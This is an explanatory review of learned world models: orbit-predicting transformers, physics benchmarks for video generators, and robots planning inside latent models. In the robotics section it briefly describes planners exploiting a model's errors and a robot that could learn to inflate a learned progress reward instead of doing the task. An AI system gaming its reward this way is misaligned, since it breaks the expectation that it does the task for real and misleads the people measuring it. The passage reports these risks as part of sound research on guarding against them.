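*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examines why the orbit transformer had failed and finds that three changes were enough for a similar network to represent forces internally.

Liu and colleagues' first change was to give the network the coordinates themselves as numbers. The 2025 team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, like a word. At the start of training, neighbouring bins have no more in common than distant ones, so the network has to learn which are close together. The finished model had learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, it couldn't compute a force that depends on distance.

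This caused a new problem, compounding error, which sent simulated planets into the sun or off to infinity. The team added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, the network predicted orbits better than the versions that used bins.

The third change was to limit how much of the past the network could see. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

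r(next) ≈ 2 r(now) − r(before) + a (Δt)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and a is the acceleration due to gravity. A network given only two positions must compute something equivalent to a. A network given a hundred can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

The team tested for this by looking for simple combinations of the network's internal values that match the force or the shape of the ellipse. In the network given two past positions, these combinations matched the force almost exactly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect) and the ellipse less closely (about 0.9). In the network given 100 positions, they matched the ellipse more closely than the force. This network also made more accurate long forecasts, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out noise.

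This shows that an ordinary transformer can learn Newtonian forces from orbits, but it also strengthens the case against judging a world model by its predictions. Someone who chose between the two networks by accuracy would pick the one that fits ellipses. Liu and colleagues knew to try two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, and a scientist studying an unknown system would not have that knowledge.

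Their setting was also easier because every planet orbited a star of the same mass, whereas the stars in the 2025 data ranged from half to five times the Sun's mass. When the star's mass is unknown, two positions don't determine the next one, because a heavier star bends the path more. The network would need at least a third position to infer the mass. Liu and colleagues also didn't run the inductive bias probe, so they showed that the force is present inside the network but not that the network would use it on a new task.

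### Tests on language models

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues ran smaller tests of this kind on eight general language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. GPT-4 scored 0.21 on this measure of compression, and the best model scored 0.53.

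In 2025, they gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times, together with the force at ten of them, and asked for the rest. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. The task is easy for anyone who recognises that Newton's law of gravitation applies, because the masses within one solar system don't change, so F = k/r², and a single known force gives k. All three models could presumably have stated the law if asked, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied.

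This test was much weaker than the full probe because it covered only five solar systems and the team couldn't fine-tune the models, which their makers keep private. All three models also date from the first half of 2025, so the results are poor evidence about the systems of late 2026.

### When a wrong model harms a planner

A wrong model does little harm while a planner stays in familiar situations and its goal doesn't change. The shortest-path taxi model gives good directions to a driver who always follows them. Some mistakes also don't affect the next decision. Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns inside the random-walk model, so when it confuses two of them, its next turn is usually still legal and it often returns to tracking the correct location.

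The taxi models had to work out their position from only the list of past turns. A planner that could read a street sign at every corner would immediately correct a mistake about its position. It would take much longer to correct a wrong map, because it would discover a false street only on reaching it.

A planner with a wrong map may also pick routes that look better on the map than they are, just as MuZero can pick actions whose value its model overestimates. The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed contains flyovers that don't exist, and these would often look like excellent shortcuts.

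The planner's own actions can also make a good predictor fail. An ellipse fitted to a spacecraft's last hundred positions predicts its path very well until it fires its engine. Just after the burn, most of the last hundred positions still belong to the old orbit, so the fitted ellipse is wrong. A model based on forces needs only the new position and velocity to predict the new path. Liu and colleagues expect such models to cope better with situations unlike their training data, though they didn't test this. A mission planner uses the model to compare engine burns, so accuracy on undisturbed orbits is the wrong thing to measure. A better test would fire the engine in the simulation at times and in directions absent from the training data, much as the taxi test used forced detours.

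## Testing generated video against real physics

The orbit networks only had to predict a planet's coordinates. A video generator predicts every pixel, so researchers can test it on scenes that nobody has reduced to coordinates, such as milk running off a table. But a generated clip can look completely real and still show something different from what would actually happen.

### How a video generator becomes a world model

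A video generator that starts from a picture of the present and produces the frames that follow is making a forecast. If x(t) is the frame at time t and a(t) is the action taken then, it draws the next frame at random from a learned distribution:

x(t+1) ~ p(x(t+1) | x(1), …, x(t), a(t))

This is the planner's transition rule, with the frames so far in place of the state. Many generators produce a clip of several seconds all at once, and their only input resembling an action is a text prompt. Interactive systems produce frames one at a time and respond to the user as they go.

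The best-known interactive system is Google DeepMind's Genie 3. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced that it turns a text prompt into a world that a user can walk through at 24 frames per second and that stays consistent for a few minutes. Each new frame depends on up to a minute of earlier ones, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds*. Users can also change the world as it runs by typing, which NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* presents as a way to model counterfactuals.

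A three-minute rollout at that rate has 4,320 frames, so staying consistent for that long is impressive. However, Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* says that Genie 3 supports minutes of interaction rather than hours and can't simulate real places with perfect accuracy. The inaccuracy matters more to a planner, because choosing a route through a real street requires a model of that street, even if an invented one may be good enough for practice.

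In its 2024 report *Video generation models as world simulators*, OpenAI called scaling up video generators a promising path towards general-purpose simulators of the physical world. The idea is that a network must learn why things happen to keep predicting what happens next in millions of clips. In *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) ask whether such models discover physical laws or are only sophisticated predictors of pixels. They point out that a child learns by pushing toys around, whereas a video model learns only from footage and never sees the effects of its own actions, which makes it very hard to tell causes from coincidences.

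### Why picture quality is the wrong measure

Engineers have long scored video by comparing pixels. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), for pixel values between 0 and 1, is

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1/MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the predicted and real pixels. Suppose a white ball covers 1% of a black frame. If a model predicts the ball just beside its true place, 2% of the pixels are wrong and the PSNR is 17 decibels. If the ball vanishes, only 1% are wrong and the PSNR rises to 20. The measure prefers the forecast that breaks the laws of physics.

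Two other popular measures, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) for images and Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) for clips, don't match individual predictions with outcomes. A neural network converts each image or clip into a list of features, and the measure compares the whole generated set with a real one:

d² = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ is a set's average features, Σ describes how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Suppose a ball hits a peg in 100 real clips, falling to the left in 50 and to the right in 50. A generator that showed the ball falling to the wrong side every time would also produce 50 of each, and its FVD could be nearly perfect.

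FVD is sometimes useful for this purpose. In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of selecting clips from a single generator and found that better FVD correlated almost perfectly with better physical accuracy, while a general score for visual quality hardly changed. FVD may help compare selections from one model's output, but it can't show whether any particular prediction was right.

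### Filming the right answer

Motamed and colleagues built Physics-IQ, a benchmark first released in January 2025 that compares generated video with real experiments. Its 66 experiments involve solids, fluids, light, heat and magnets, and include falling dominoes and a ball rolling into a rubber duck. The researchers ran each experiment twice and filmed it from three angles. Each video lasts eight seconds. A model gets a text description and either the first three seconds of video or only the last frame of that segment, and has to generate the remaining five seconds.

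A program then marks every pixel that changes noticeably between neighbouring frames, in both the real and the generated clip. It compares the marked areas by their intersection over union (IoU), the area marked in both clips divided by the area marked in either. The benchmark has four measures:

- Spatial IoU compares where anything moved during the five seconds.
- Spatiotemporal IoU compares where things moved in each frame, so the timing has to be right too.
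- Weighted spatial IoU compares how much of the time each place was moving.
- Mean squared error compares the pixels directly.

The score is the model's IoU divided by the IoU between the two takes of the real experiment. Suppose a real ball changes 100 pixels, a generated ball changes 100, and 60 of them coincide. The model's IoU is 60/140, or 0.43. If the second real take also changes 100 pixels and shares 80 with the first, the IoU between the takes is 80/120, or 0.67, and the model scores 0.43/0.67, or 64%. This adjustment is large because, on average, the two takes of a real experiment have a spatial IoU of only about 0.66 and a spatiotemporal IoU of about 0.53.

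The early scores were low. On a scale where a second take of the same scene scores 100, *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 10.0 for OpenAI's original Sora, 20.3 for VideoPoet and 22.8 for Runway's Gen 3 when the models started from a single image. Motamed and colleagues also showed an AI model pairs of real and generated clips and had it try to identify the generated one. Sora's clips were the hardest to identify, yet Sora had the lowest physics score. They concluded that how real a video looks is largely unrelated to how physically accurate it is.

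That conclusion relied on only a few models, and Sora's result may have had another cause. Sora often moved the camera when the prompt asked for a fixed shot. A moving camera changes pixels all over the frame, so the program marks motion everywhere, even if the objects behave correctly.

### What the audit found

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked all 198 test clips and found problems in more than half. In 69 cases the text prompt was unclear or wrong. One prompt described a ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck but didn't give the ball's speed, so nobody could know whether it would reach the duck. In 59 cases the real video contained motion unrelated to the experiment, such as a grabber tool swinging after it had dropped its object, and a model lost points for failing to predict that motion.

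The team rewrote the prompts, following each model maker's advice on wording, and froze the irrelevant motion in the reference videos. They also changed the scoring. The original benchmark averaged each measure over all clips before comparing it with the second takes, so experiments whose two takes differ a lot counted for less than they should, and those that repeat closely counted for more. The new score treats each clip separately:

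score = ¼ [min(1, S/S₂) + min(1, T/T₂) + min(1, W/W₂) + min(1, M₂/M)]

S, T and W are the three overlap measures for the generated clip, M is its mean squared error, and the subscript 2 marks the values for the second take. The team tested six models that start from one image, under the original rules and under the new ones:

| Model | Original Physics-IQ | Physics-IQ Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
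| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |

Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third, partly because some of its points had come from irrelevant motion. Sora 2's score doubled, mainly because the new prompts stopped much of its unwanted camera movement. Changing only the formula left the ranking unchanged, so the errors in the ranking had come from the prompts and the reference videos.

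Scores can also go out of date quickly. Under the original rules, Sora 2's score fell from 42.8 in October 2025 to 13.5 in December and 12.7 in April 2026. Outsiders use the model through OpenAI's servers, so only OpenAI can see what changed. A planner that relied on a world model hosted by another company would need to keep retesting it.

Scores had risen by September 2026. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) lists NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Super as having the top published score from a single image, at 42.7, followed by MiniMax H3 at 39.8. Models given three seconds of video scored somewhat higher, with MAGI-1 at 48.4 and Cosmos 3 Super at 48.0. A second filming of the same experiments would score 100. The scores measure average overlap, so a score of 48 doesn't mean that a model gets 48% of events right.

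### Does scaling teach physical laws?

A benchmark score can't show whether a model predicts a ball's fall from a physical law or from similar examples in its training data. Kang and colleagues distinguished between these explanations in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024) by training generators only on simple simulated videos, in which they controlled every speed, size and colour. The videos showed balls rolling at constant speed, colliding or flying in an arc.

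When the test balls had speeds and sizes within the training range, bigger models and more data made the errors very small. Outside that range, the errors were about ten times larger, and scaling up hardly helped. A model that had learned that a free ball keeps its speed would have made small errors there too.

The mistakes suggested that the models were copying similar training examples. One model saw only fast balls during training, some moving left and some moving right. Given a slow ball rolling to the right, it sometimes made the ball turn around after a few frames, presumably because a slow ball was about equally similar to both kinds of example. Another model saw only red balls and blue squares. Given a blue ball, it turned the ball into a blue square. The models generally matched new cases to old ones by colour first, then size, then speed, and then shape.

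Scaling helped much more when the test scenes combined familiar objects in new ways. When Kang and colleagues increased the number of object combinations in training from 6 to 60, the share of visibly wrong videos for unseen combinations fell from 67% to 10%. Like the taxi experiments, this suggests that variety in the training data matters more than quantity. It is also the best argument for scaling, since most everyday scenes are new combinations of familiar things, though the argument is weaker when a planner is considering something nobody has filmed.

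Later results on commercial-scale models are mixed. Cosmos 3 Super has four times as many parameters as Cosmos 3 Nano. Given a single image and an expanded prompt, Super scores 42.7 on Physics-IQ Verified and Nano scores 37.3. Given three seconds of video, their scores are closer, at 48.0 and 46.5. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* describes a way to close the gap without a bigger generator. The method adds internal slots to Nano that start with another network's forecast of the scene, and trains them to match what really happened. With less than half a percent more parameters, Nano reached 43.6 from a single image and 49.5 from video.

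Internò and colleagues report a test closer to Kang's question, using pairs of computer-rendered clips that differ only in that one breaks a physical law, for example by reversing gravity. Twelve video generators preferred the physically correct clip between 39% and 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Those generators are older than the best models of late 2026, and rendered clips may differ too much from the real film used in training, so this is weak evidence about the newest models. But together with the transformer that predicted orbits without learning Newton's force law, the result gives little reason to assume that video generators produce accurate video by applying general laws.

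### What happens over several rounds

Physics-IQ tests five seconds of generated video in which nobody intervenes, but a planner needs longer rollouts in which it acts repeatedly. In *World Reasoning Arena*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave eight systems the same starting scenes and nine successive instructions. Each round continued from the video the system had generated in the previous one.

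Consistency fell over successive rounds for every system as errors compounded. The open model WAN 2.1 dropped from about 90% to 30%, equivalent to losing about an eighth of its remaining consistency each round. Most systems were below 75% after the fifth or sixth round, and MiniMax, Cosmos 1 and Gen 3 were below 60% after the seventh. A system called PAN declined much more slowly and scored highest from the third round on. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a training method that keeps neighbouring frames consistent.

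They also tested whether the systems follow instructions, using an AI model as the judge. The systems did better at moving a person or vehicle than at changing the scene around it, such as by starting a rainstorm on a forest road. No system scored above 60% on scene changes.

The team that built the benchmark also built PAN. The overall consistency score is the first round's score, reduced according to how far later rounds depart from it, which favours a system with a flat curve like PAN's. More importantly, the test checks whether the content matches the instructions and the style stays the same, but doesn't compare anything with a real outcome. A system could keep a kitchen looking like the same kitchen for nine rounds even if every glass that fell off the counter bounced. So although the decline is good evidence that long rollouts fail, a flat curve doesn't show that they are accurate.

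### One filmed outcome among several

Physics-IQ does use real outcomes, but it counts only the filmed one as correct. Suppose a pencil is balanced on its tip and released, and in the first take it falls to the left. A generated video in which it falls to the right is just as physically plausible, yet it would score close to zero if the pencil also fell left in the second take. If the pencil fell right in the second take, the two real videos would hardly overlap, and almost any generated video could match that low overlap and get full marks on the overlap measures. Rädsch and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark can penalise a valid alternative and that it doesn't check whether energy or momentum is conserved.

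Two takes can't show the range of possible outcomes. A better test would be to film the pencil a hundred times and check whether it falls in each direction about as often in the generated videos. Weather services do something similar when they check whether the spread of an ensemble of forecasts matches its errors. The test would be expensive, but when the outcome is uncertain, a planner needs the generator to get these frequencies right.

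*Physics Question Scene Graph* (Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues, 2026) evaluates generated videos without a reference video. An AI model turns each prompt into yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a ball, whether the grabber lets it go, and whether the pillow dents when the ball lands. If the answer to one question is no, any question that depends on it also counts as no. The method accepts any plausible outcome and shows where a video went wrong. But the best automatic version had a correlation of only 0.48 with human ratings, and the best AI model answered only about 65% of the questions correctly. Mistakes by the model answering the questions may, for now, hide real differences between video generators.

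### Raising the score without a better generator

Developers now train and tune their models with Physics-IQ in mind, and some gains are weak evidence of better physics in general. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* describes a small Cosmos model that was trained on the centre camera's view of each experiment and then tested on the left and right views. With ordinary training, the model scored 41, whereas without this training it scores about 31 on the full benchmark. It had already seen every experiment from another angle, so much of the gain may come from remembering these 66 events.

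Developers can also generate many clips and submit the best one. Yuan and colleagues made 16 clips for each test and kept the one that differed least from the coming frames forecast by V-JEPA 2, a latent world model from Meta. Together with a technique that steers the generator towards such clips, this selection method raised MAGI-1's score on the original benchmark to 62.0. They argue that poor physics comes partly from how people sample from video generators, because the generators can already produce better clips.

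Internò and colleagues used a simpler selector that measures how smoothly a clip moves through the feature space of networks trained on still images. Using it to choose the best of 16 clips raised MAGI-1's score from 50.0 to 64.5 without changing the generator. Always choosing the clip that scored highest against the true outcome would have raised it to 72.9.

Neither real selector sees the outcome, so a planner could use the same method. Together, the generator and selector forecast better than the generator alone, and generating the clips takes 16 times as much computation. But the gain shouldn't count as evidence that the generator has learned more physics. The gap between 50.0 and 72.9 also shows how much the clips differ, though some of it comes from the perfect selector picking clips that match the outcome by luck. Many of the experiments have nearly the same outcome each time, so a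 generator that modeled them accurately would produce 16 similar clips.

A selector can also misjudge clips. Internò and colleagues note that their measure gives the same result when a clip is played backwards, so it can't distinguish a vase breaking from a vase reassembling itself. The clips chosen by higher-scoring selectors also contained less motion. This helps on Physics-IQ, where the camera is fixed and only one thing happens, but a planner using such a selector might discard a clip that realistically shows something going wrong unexpectedly. The risk is greater when people use generated video to train or rank robot policies, because a policy can learn to exploit errors the selector misses.

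## Robots that plan inside learned models

Robots that plan inside a learned model test it more severely than a video benchmark does, because the robot has to carry out the plan. If the model wrongly predicts that a cup will slide when pushed, the robot knocks it over. Most of these robots move objects on a table and plan only seconds ahead, but even a few seconds can require a hundred predictions in a row.

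### How errors grow along a rollout

Suppose a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.99, and its mistakes at different steps are independent. The probability that a 100-step rollout is right throughout is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A five-step rollout is right 95% of the time. For a 100-step rollout to be right 90% of the time, each step would have to be right 99.9% of the time.

In practice, a world model's mistakes aren't independent. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, point out that developers usually train a model to predict the next state from true earlier states. In a rollout, the model works from its own predictions, which differ slightly from anything in its training data, so one mistake makes the next more likely. During training, Tang and colleagues therefore replace the true states in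 the model's input with predicted ones, a few at a time. Other mistakes disappear as the rollout continues. If a model predicts that a ball will land in a bowl a centimetre from the right place, the predicted ball still ends up at the bottom.

A planner needs the right value for a plan more than it needs every step to be right. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh used in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), connects the two. Let ε be the model's largest one-step error, meaning the most that its probability for any set of next states can differ from the true probability, over all states and actions. Suppose that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, that the model gets the rewards right, and that γ discounts later rewards as before. Then for any fixed way of acting, the true value V and the model's value V̂ satisfy

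|V − V̂| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

The bound grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. A longer plan has more steps at which an error can happen, and each error can affect more of the later steps. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 99 and the highest possible value is 100, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing.

The bound is often pessimistic because it assumes that every error does as much harm as possible. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of breaking down permanently at each step, and its model leaves this out. This is about as harmful as an error of that size can be, but the model's value estimate is 100 when the true value is about 50, which is only half the error the bound allows.

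The lemma also counts near misses as complete failures. If nothing in the world is random and a model always puts the cup 1 mm from its true place, ε is 1. A version that measures distances, like the pinball calculation, is more useful here. Each bounce multiplied the pinball's error by about 5, but if friction or a firm grip steadies an object, each step may multiply the error by only 0.9. If each step also adds a new error e, the total then never exceeds 10e, however long the rollout.

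The lemma can also mislead in the other direction. It requires the largest error over all states and actions, but engineers usually measure the average error on recorded data, and a planner may well choose actions that are not in that data.

### Plans that exploit the model's errors

When a robot searches for the best plan, the estimate for the plan it picks tends to be too high, even if the model is unbiased. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the model's estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point. The plan with the highest estimate will be overrated by about 3.2 points on average. With 100 plans, it would be overrated by about 2.5 points, so a more thorough search leads to a larger overestimate.

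A learned model's errors do more harm to planning because they aren't random. If people recorded only gentle pushes, the model has little basis for predicting a hard shove and may predict that a cup will glide upright across the table. A planner that gives faster plans higher scores will then choose the shove. Researchers call this model exploitation. It happens because the planner searches for high scores, and some of the highest come from the model's mistakes.

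A robot can also exploit a learned reward. Tang and colleagues trained a network to estimate how far a task had progressed, but only on expert demonstrations, so its estimates were unreliable elsewhere. They worried that a robot rewarded for estimated progress would learn to raise the estimate instead of doing the task, so they used the network only to choose starting points for rollouts, where mistaking 90% progress for 70% does little harm. Their rewards came from a separate network that detects success, but that network is also learned and could be exploited.

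Short rollouts leave less room for such errors. *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (Schäfer, Moller and colleagues, 2026) tests DreamerV3, an agent that learns by practising inside its own world model. When it practised walking in rollouts of 15 steps, the resulting policy earned a reward of about 955. With 64 steps, the policy earned about 400 and training was unstable. Schäfer and colleagues caution that long rollouts can cause problems in DreamerV3 for several reasons.

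Another defence is model predictive control, in which the robot plans a few steps ahead, carries out only the first, observes the result, and plans again from there. An error in one rollout then doesn't carry over into the starting state of the next. If the model is right 99% of the time per step, each five-step rollout has about a 95% chance of being correct, however long the task takes.

Re-planning limits the damage from a model's errors but doesn't correct the model. If the model overestimates how well hard shoves work, the robot may choose another one from its new position. A new observation also comes too late if the first shove has tipped the cup over.

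### LeCun's case for leaving out the pixels

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that a world model shouldn't predict every detail of the future. Much of what a camera records is unpredictable and irrelevant. When a car drives down a street lined with trees, nobody can predict how each leaf will move, and the driver doesn't need to know. A network trained to predict every pixel will use much of its capacity on the leaves and still predict their movement incorrectly.

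His alternative is a latent world model. As in MuZero, an encoder E turns each image x(t) into a list of numbers, z(t) = E(x(t)), and a predictor g forecasts the next list. But training here directly reduces the error in that forecast, which MuZero's training ignores:

|g(z(t), a(t)) − z(t+1)|²

The encoder can lower this error by omitting the leaves from z. It could also do so by giving every image the same list, which would make the next list perfectly predictable but useless. To prevent this collapse, some developers freeze an encoder that was trained earlier. LeWorldModel, a small latent model from 2026, is instead trained with an extra term that keeps the lists spread out.

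LeCun's argument is strongest against models that make a single forecast, which blurs both leaves and storms. It is weaker against models that sample possible futures, as GenCast does, because a sampled leaf can be sharp and plausible even if it is in the wrong place. The remaining objection is that predicting such detail takes computation, which matters when a robot has to compare hundreds of plans before it moves.

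An encoder that drops detail may discard something that turns out to matter, such as a thin film of oil on the table. Other software may also be unable to use the latent state. Jain, Wu and colleagues (2026) wanted to test robot policies that take camera images as input, so in *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* they chose latent states that a decoder can turn back into pictures.

### One planning cycle of V-JEPA 2

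V-JEPA 2, the Meta model that helped select video clips in the last section, can also control a robot arm. Its makers described this in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). They trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, froze it, and then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recorded robot movements. The user gives the robot a picture of the goal, such as a cup standing on a plate. The robot then repeats this cycle:

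1. It takes a camera image and encodes both that image and the goal picture.
2. The planner draws several hundred candidate actions, or short sequences of them, at random.
3. The predictor forecasts the latent state that each candidate would lead to.
4. The planner scores each candidate by how far its predicted state is from the encoded goal.
5. It keeps the best few candidates, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats the scoring several times. This search is called the cross-entropy method.
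6. The robot carries out the first action of the winning sequence and takes a new image.

The team tried this on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. The arms always reached a given position, and they picked up an object and put it in the right place in 65 to 80% of attempts, depending on the object. Planning each action took about 16 seconds. That is faster than a large video generator, which needed minutes for the same search, but far too slow to react to a falling object.

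For picking and placing, the user also had to supply pictures of intermediate goals, showing the object in the gripper and then near its destination, so the robot didn't work out the order of the stages itself. Experiments in 2026 suggest that this help matters a great deal.

### A perfect simulator with a short rollout

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, asked how far away a goal can be before such a planner stops choosing good actions. They used simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects or works a mechanism. An expert program needed 16 to 53 steps to finish them. The planner's rollouts were five steps long, and it scored an action sequence by the smallest distance to the target along its rollout:

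J = min over k ≤ 5 of [1 − cos(predicted state after k steps, target state)]

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a lower J is better.

They first tested whether the score ranked good actions above random ones. At points along an expert's run, they compared the expert's next five actions with 100 random sequences and checked whether at least 90% of the random ones scored worse. With five encoders, this held for targets up to five or ten steps ahead, but never for the finished task. A predictor 81 times larger made better predictions but did not extend this range. Training the predictor on its own outputs for five steps instead of one extended the range from five steps to ten, but training it this way for up to 20 steps did not extend it further.

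To test whether compounding prediction errors caused planning to fail on distant targets, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts every outcome exactly. Success still fell from 92% to 41% when they moved the target from five steps ahead to 20. The learned model did almost as well at 20 steps, succeeding 40% of the time.

The problem is the score, which rewards closeness to the final picture. To pick up a block and put it on a shelf, the gripper must first move down to the block, possibly away from the shelf. A planner that looks five steps ahead gives this move no credit. When the target lies well beyond the rollout, good and bad sequences also end up about equally far from it, so the planner can't distinguish them.

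In full attempts at the 16 tasks, using an encoder called V-JEPA 2.1, the success rates were:

| What the planner had to work with | Five-step rollouts | Thirty-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| First image only, then its own predictions | 23% | 36% |
| New image after every step | 30% | 52% |
| New image, and subgoals five steps ahead | 76% | not given |

Re-planning helped much more when the rollout was long enough to reach the goal. The thirty-step planner used six times as much computation as the five-step planner, but it still reached 47% when limited to the same amount. Longer rollouts were therefore worth using here, even though they accumulate more error.

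The planner succeeded 76% of the time using subgoals from an expert's run of the same episode, so somebody had already solved the task. But it didn't simply copy the solution, since an untrained predictor with the same subgoals succeeded only 0.8% of the time in an earlier comparison. Finding good subgoals without an expert is still an open problem.

The result also covers only plans scored by distance. MuZero searches with an estimate of the reward still to come, which can credit a detour that a distance score would penalise. WEAVER, Jain and colleagues' model, uses a similar estimate for what happens after the rollout ends. Alrasheed and colleagues haven't tested such systems. Their only evidence from real robots comes from recordings. On these, the version of V-JEPA 2 made for robots favoured the recorded actions when the target was one step ahead, but was close to chance when it was ten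 steps ahead.

They also tried using a vision-language-action model, or VLA, to propose actions. A VLA is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. On its own, their VLA succeeded 65% of the time. When it proposed eight action sequences and the world model picked the one closest to an expert subgoal, success rose to 77%. A short list of sensible proposals also gives a planner less opportunity to exploit the model. But both versions almost always failed on tasks with new objects or movements, since the world model can't pick a good action if the VLA doesn't propose one.

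### When the least accurate model plans best

If planning toward a distant target can fail even with a perfect predictor, a model's one-step error may be a poor measure of how well a robot will plan with it. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found an example while trying to reproduce the published results of LeWorldModel. In this very simple task, a dot must move to a goal in an arena of two rooms joined by a door.

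Singh compared three trained models: the original LeWorldModel release, an early version of his own, and a later version that corrected several data-handling mistakes. Each goal was a position the dot had reached in a recording, 25 steps after the start for near goals and 100 steps after for far goals. An error of 1 means a model predicts no better than assuming nothing moves.

| Model | One-step error | Near goals, 50 steps allowed | Far goals, 50 steps | Far goals, 150 steps |
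|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 0.83 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released model | 0.41 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Corrected version | 0.12 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | none | 18% | 0% | 2% |

The models that predicted better also planned better when the goal was near, but when it was far, the least accurate model planned best by a wide margin. With 50 steps allowed, the two more accurate models ended up further from the goal on average than random movement did, because they kept overshooting it.

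Singh suggests that an accurate model makes the differences between plans look sharper, so the planner chooses the most extreme movements. He didn't test this, and the result could instead come from the number of frames used for each prediction, since the early version used only the latest frame while the other two used three. The early version also differed from the corrected one in its learning rate and other training settings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of accuracy. Each model was trained only once, and each percentage comes from 50 attempts.

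Alrasheed and colleagues' result offers part of an explanation. Singh's planner made 25-step rollouts, in five blocks of five steps, which reached about as far as the near goals but fell well short of the far ones. The planner also carried out all 25 steps before observing again, so it could plan only twice in 50 steps. That would explain why the far goals were hard, but not why the early version did so much better on them.

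A single score can hide how quickly a model's errors grow. Suppose model A is wrong by 1 mm after one step and its error grows by 10% per step, while model B starts at 3 mm and its error grows by 2% per step. After five steps, A is still about twice as accurate. B becomes more accurate at around 15 steps, and after 50 more steps A is off by more than 10 cm and B by about 1 cm. A benchmark that stopped at five steps would rank A higher, even for tasks that need much longer predictions.

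Success rates also mean little without the distance to the goal. LeWorldModel reports that planning with its model reached about 87% of goals. Singh tested the released model and got 84% with the goal distance and time limit in its code, but 14% with those in the paper's appendix. A buyer would learn much more from success rates measured at several distances.

### Walking on a slippery floor

Compounding error is a general name for the decline and doesn't identify what the model gets wrong. Schäfer and colleagues proposed a more specific explanation, that world models tend to continue a movement smoothly without representing the forces behind it, such as friction and weight.

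They tested DreamerV3's model of a simulated two-legged walker on floors with 13 levels of friction. On slippery floors the real (simulated) walker did badly. Its reward fell from about 650 at a friction of 0.5 to about 200 at 0.1. The team gave the model the first five observations from each floor and let it predict the next 64 steps, about 1.6 seconds. They then measured how far each new state departed from a simple continuation of the last:

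error = average of |x(t+1) − kin(x(t))|²

Here x is the height and vertical speed of the walker's body, and kin advances it at constant speed. The departure from this constant-speed motion grew in the simulator as the floor got more slippery, but stayed about the same in the model's rollouts. A planner using this model would therefore predict much the same walk on ice as on carpet.

This is good evidence that the rollouts ignored friction, but it doesn't show that the model merely continues the motion. A model that did only that would have zero error, and over 64 steps DreamerV3's error was about 30 times the real walker's. Its predictions were jerky in the wrong way rather than too smooth.

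Missing information may also explain part of the result. Five observations cover less than one stride, so the walker may not have slipped yet. If it hadn't, even a perfect model couldn't have known how slippery the floor was. Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge this and propose observing for longer or giving the model the friction value directly. They also tested only one body and one family of models.

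### Ranking robot policies inside a model

A world model that predicts some movements incorrectly can still be useful if it shows which of several robot policies works best. Testing policies on real robots is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project that needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials. A developer would save most of this time if policies that succeed more often in a world model also succeed more often in reality.

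The usual measure is the correlation between policies' success rates in the model and in reality. Suppose three policies succeed 80, 60 and 40% of the time in reality and 40, 30 and 20% in the model. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the model halves every rate. A high correlation is enough for choosing the best policy, but deciding whether that policy is safe enough to use requires accurate success rates.

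Jain and colleagues tested WEAVER on five real tasks, including stacking bowls and pouring coffee beans. They first fine-tuned the model on 50 recorded attempts at each task, then compared its predictions with real results using 20 further attempts per task. People watched the generated videos and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The success rates based on their judgments had a correlation of 0.87 with the real rates. Without fine-tuning, the model tended to underestimate how well the policies performed, and it had particular trouble with the beans.

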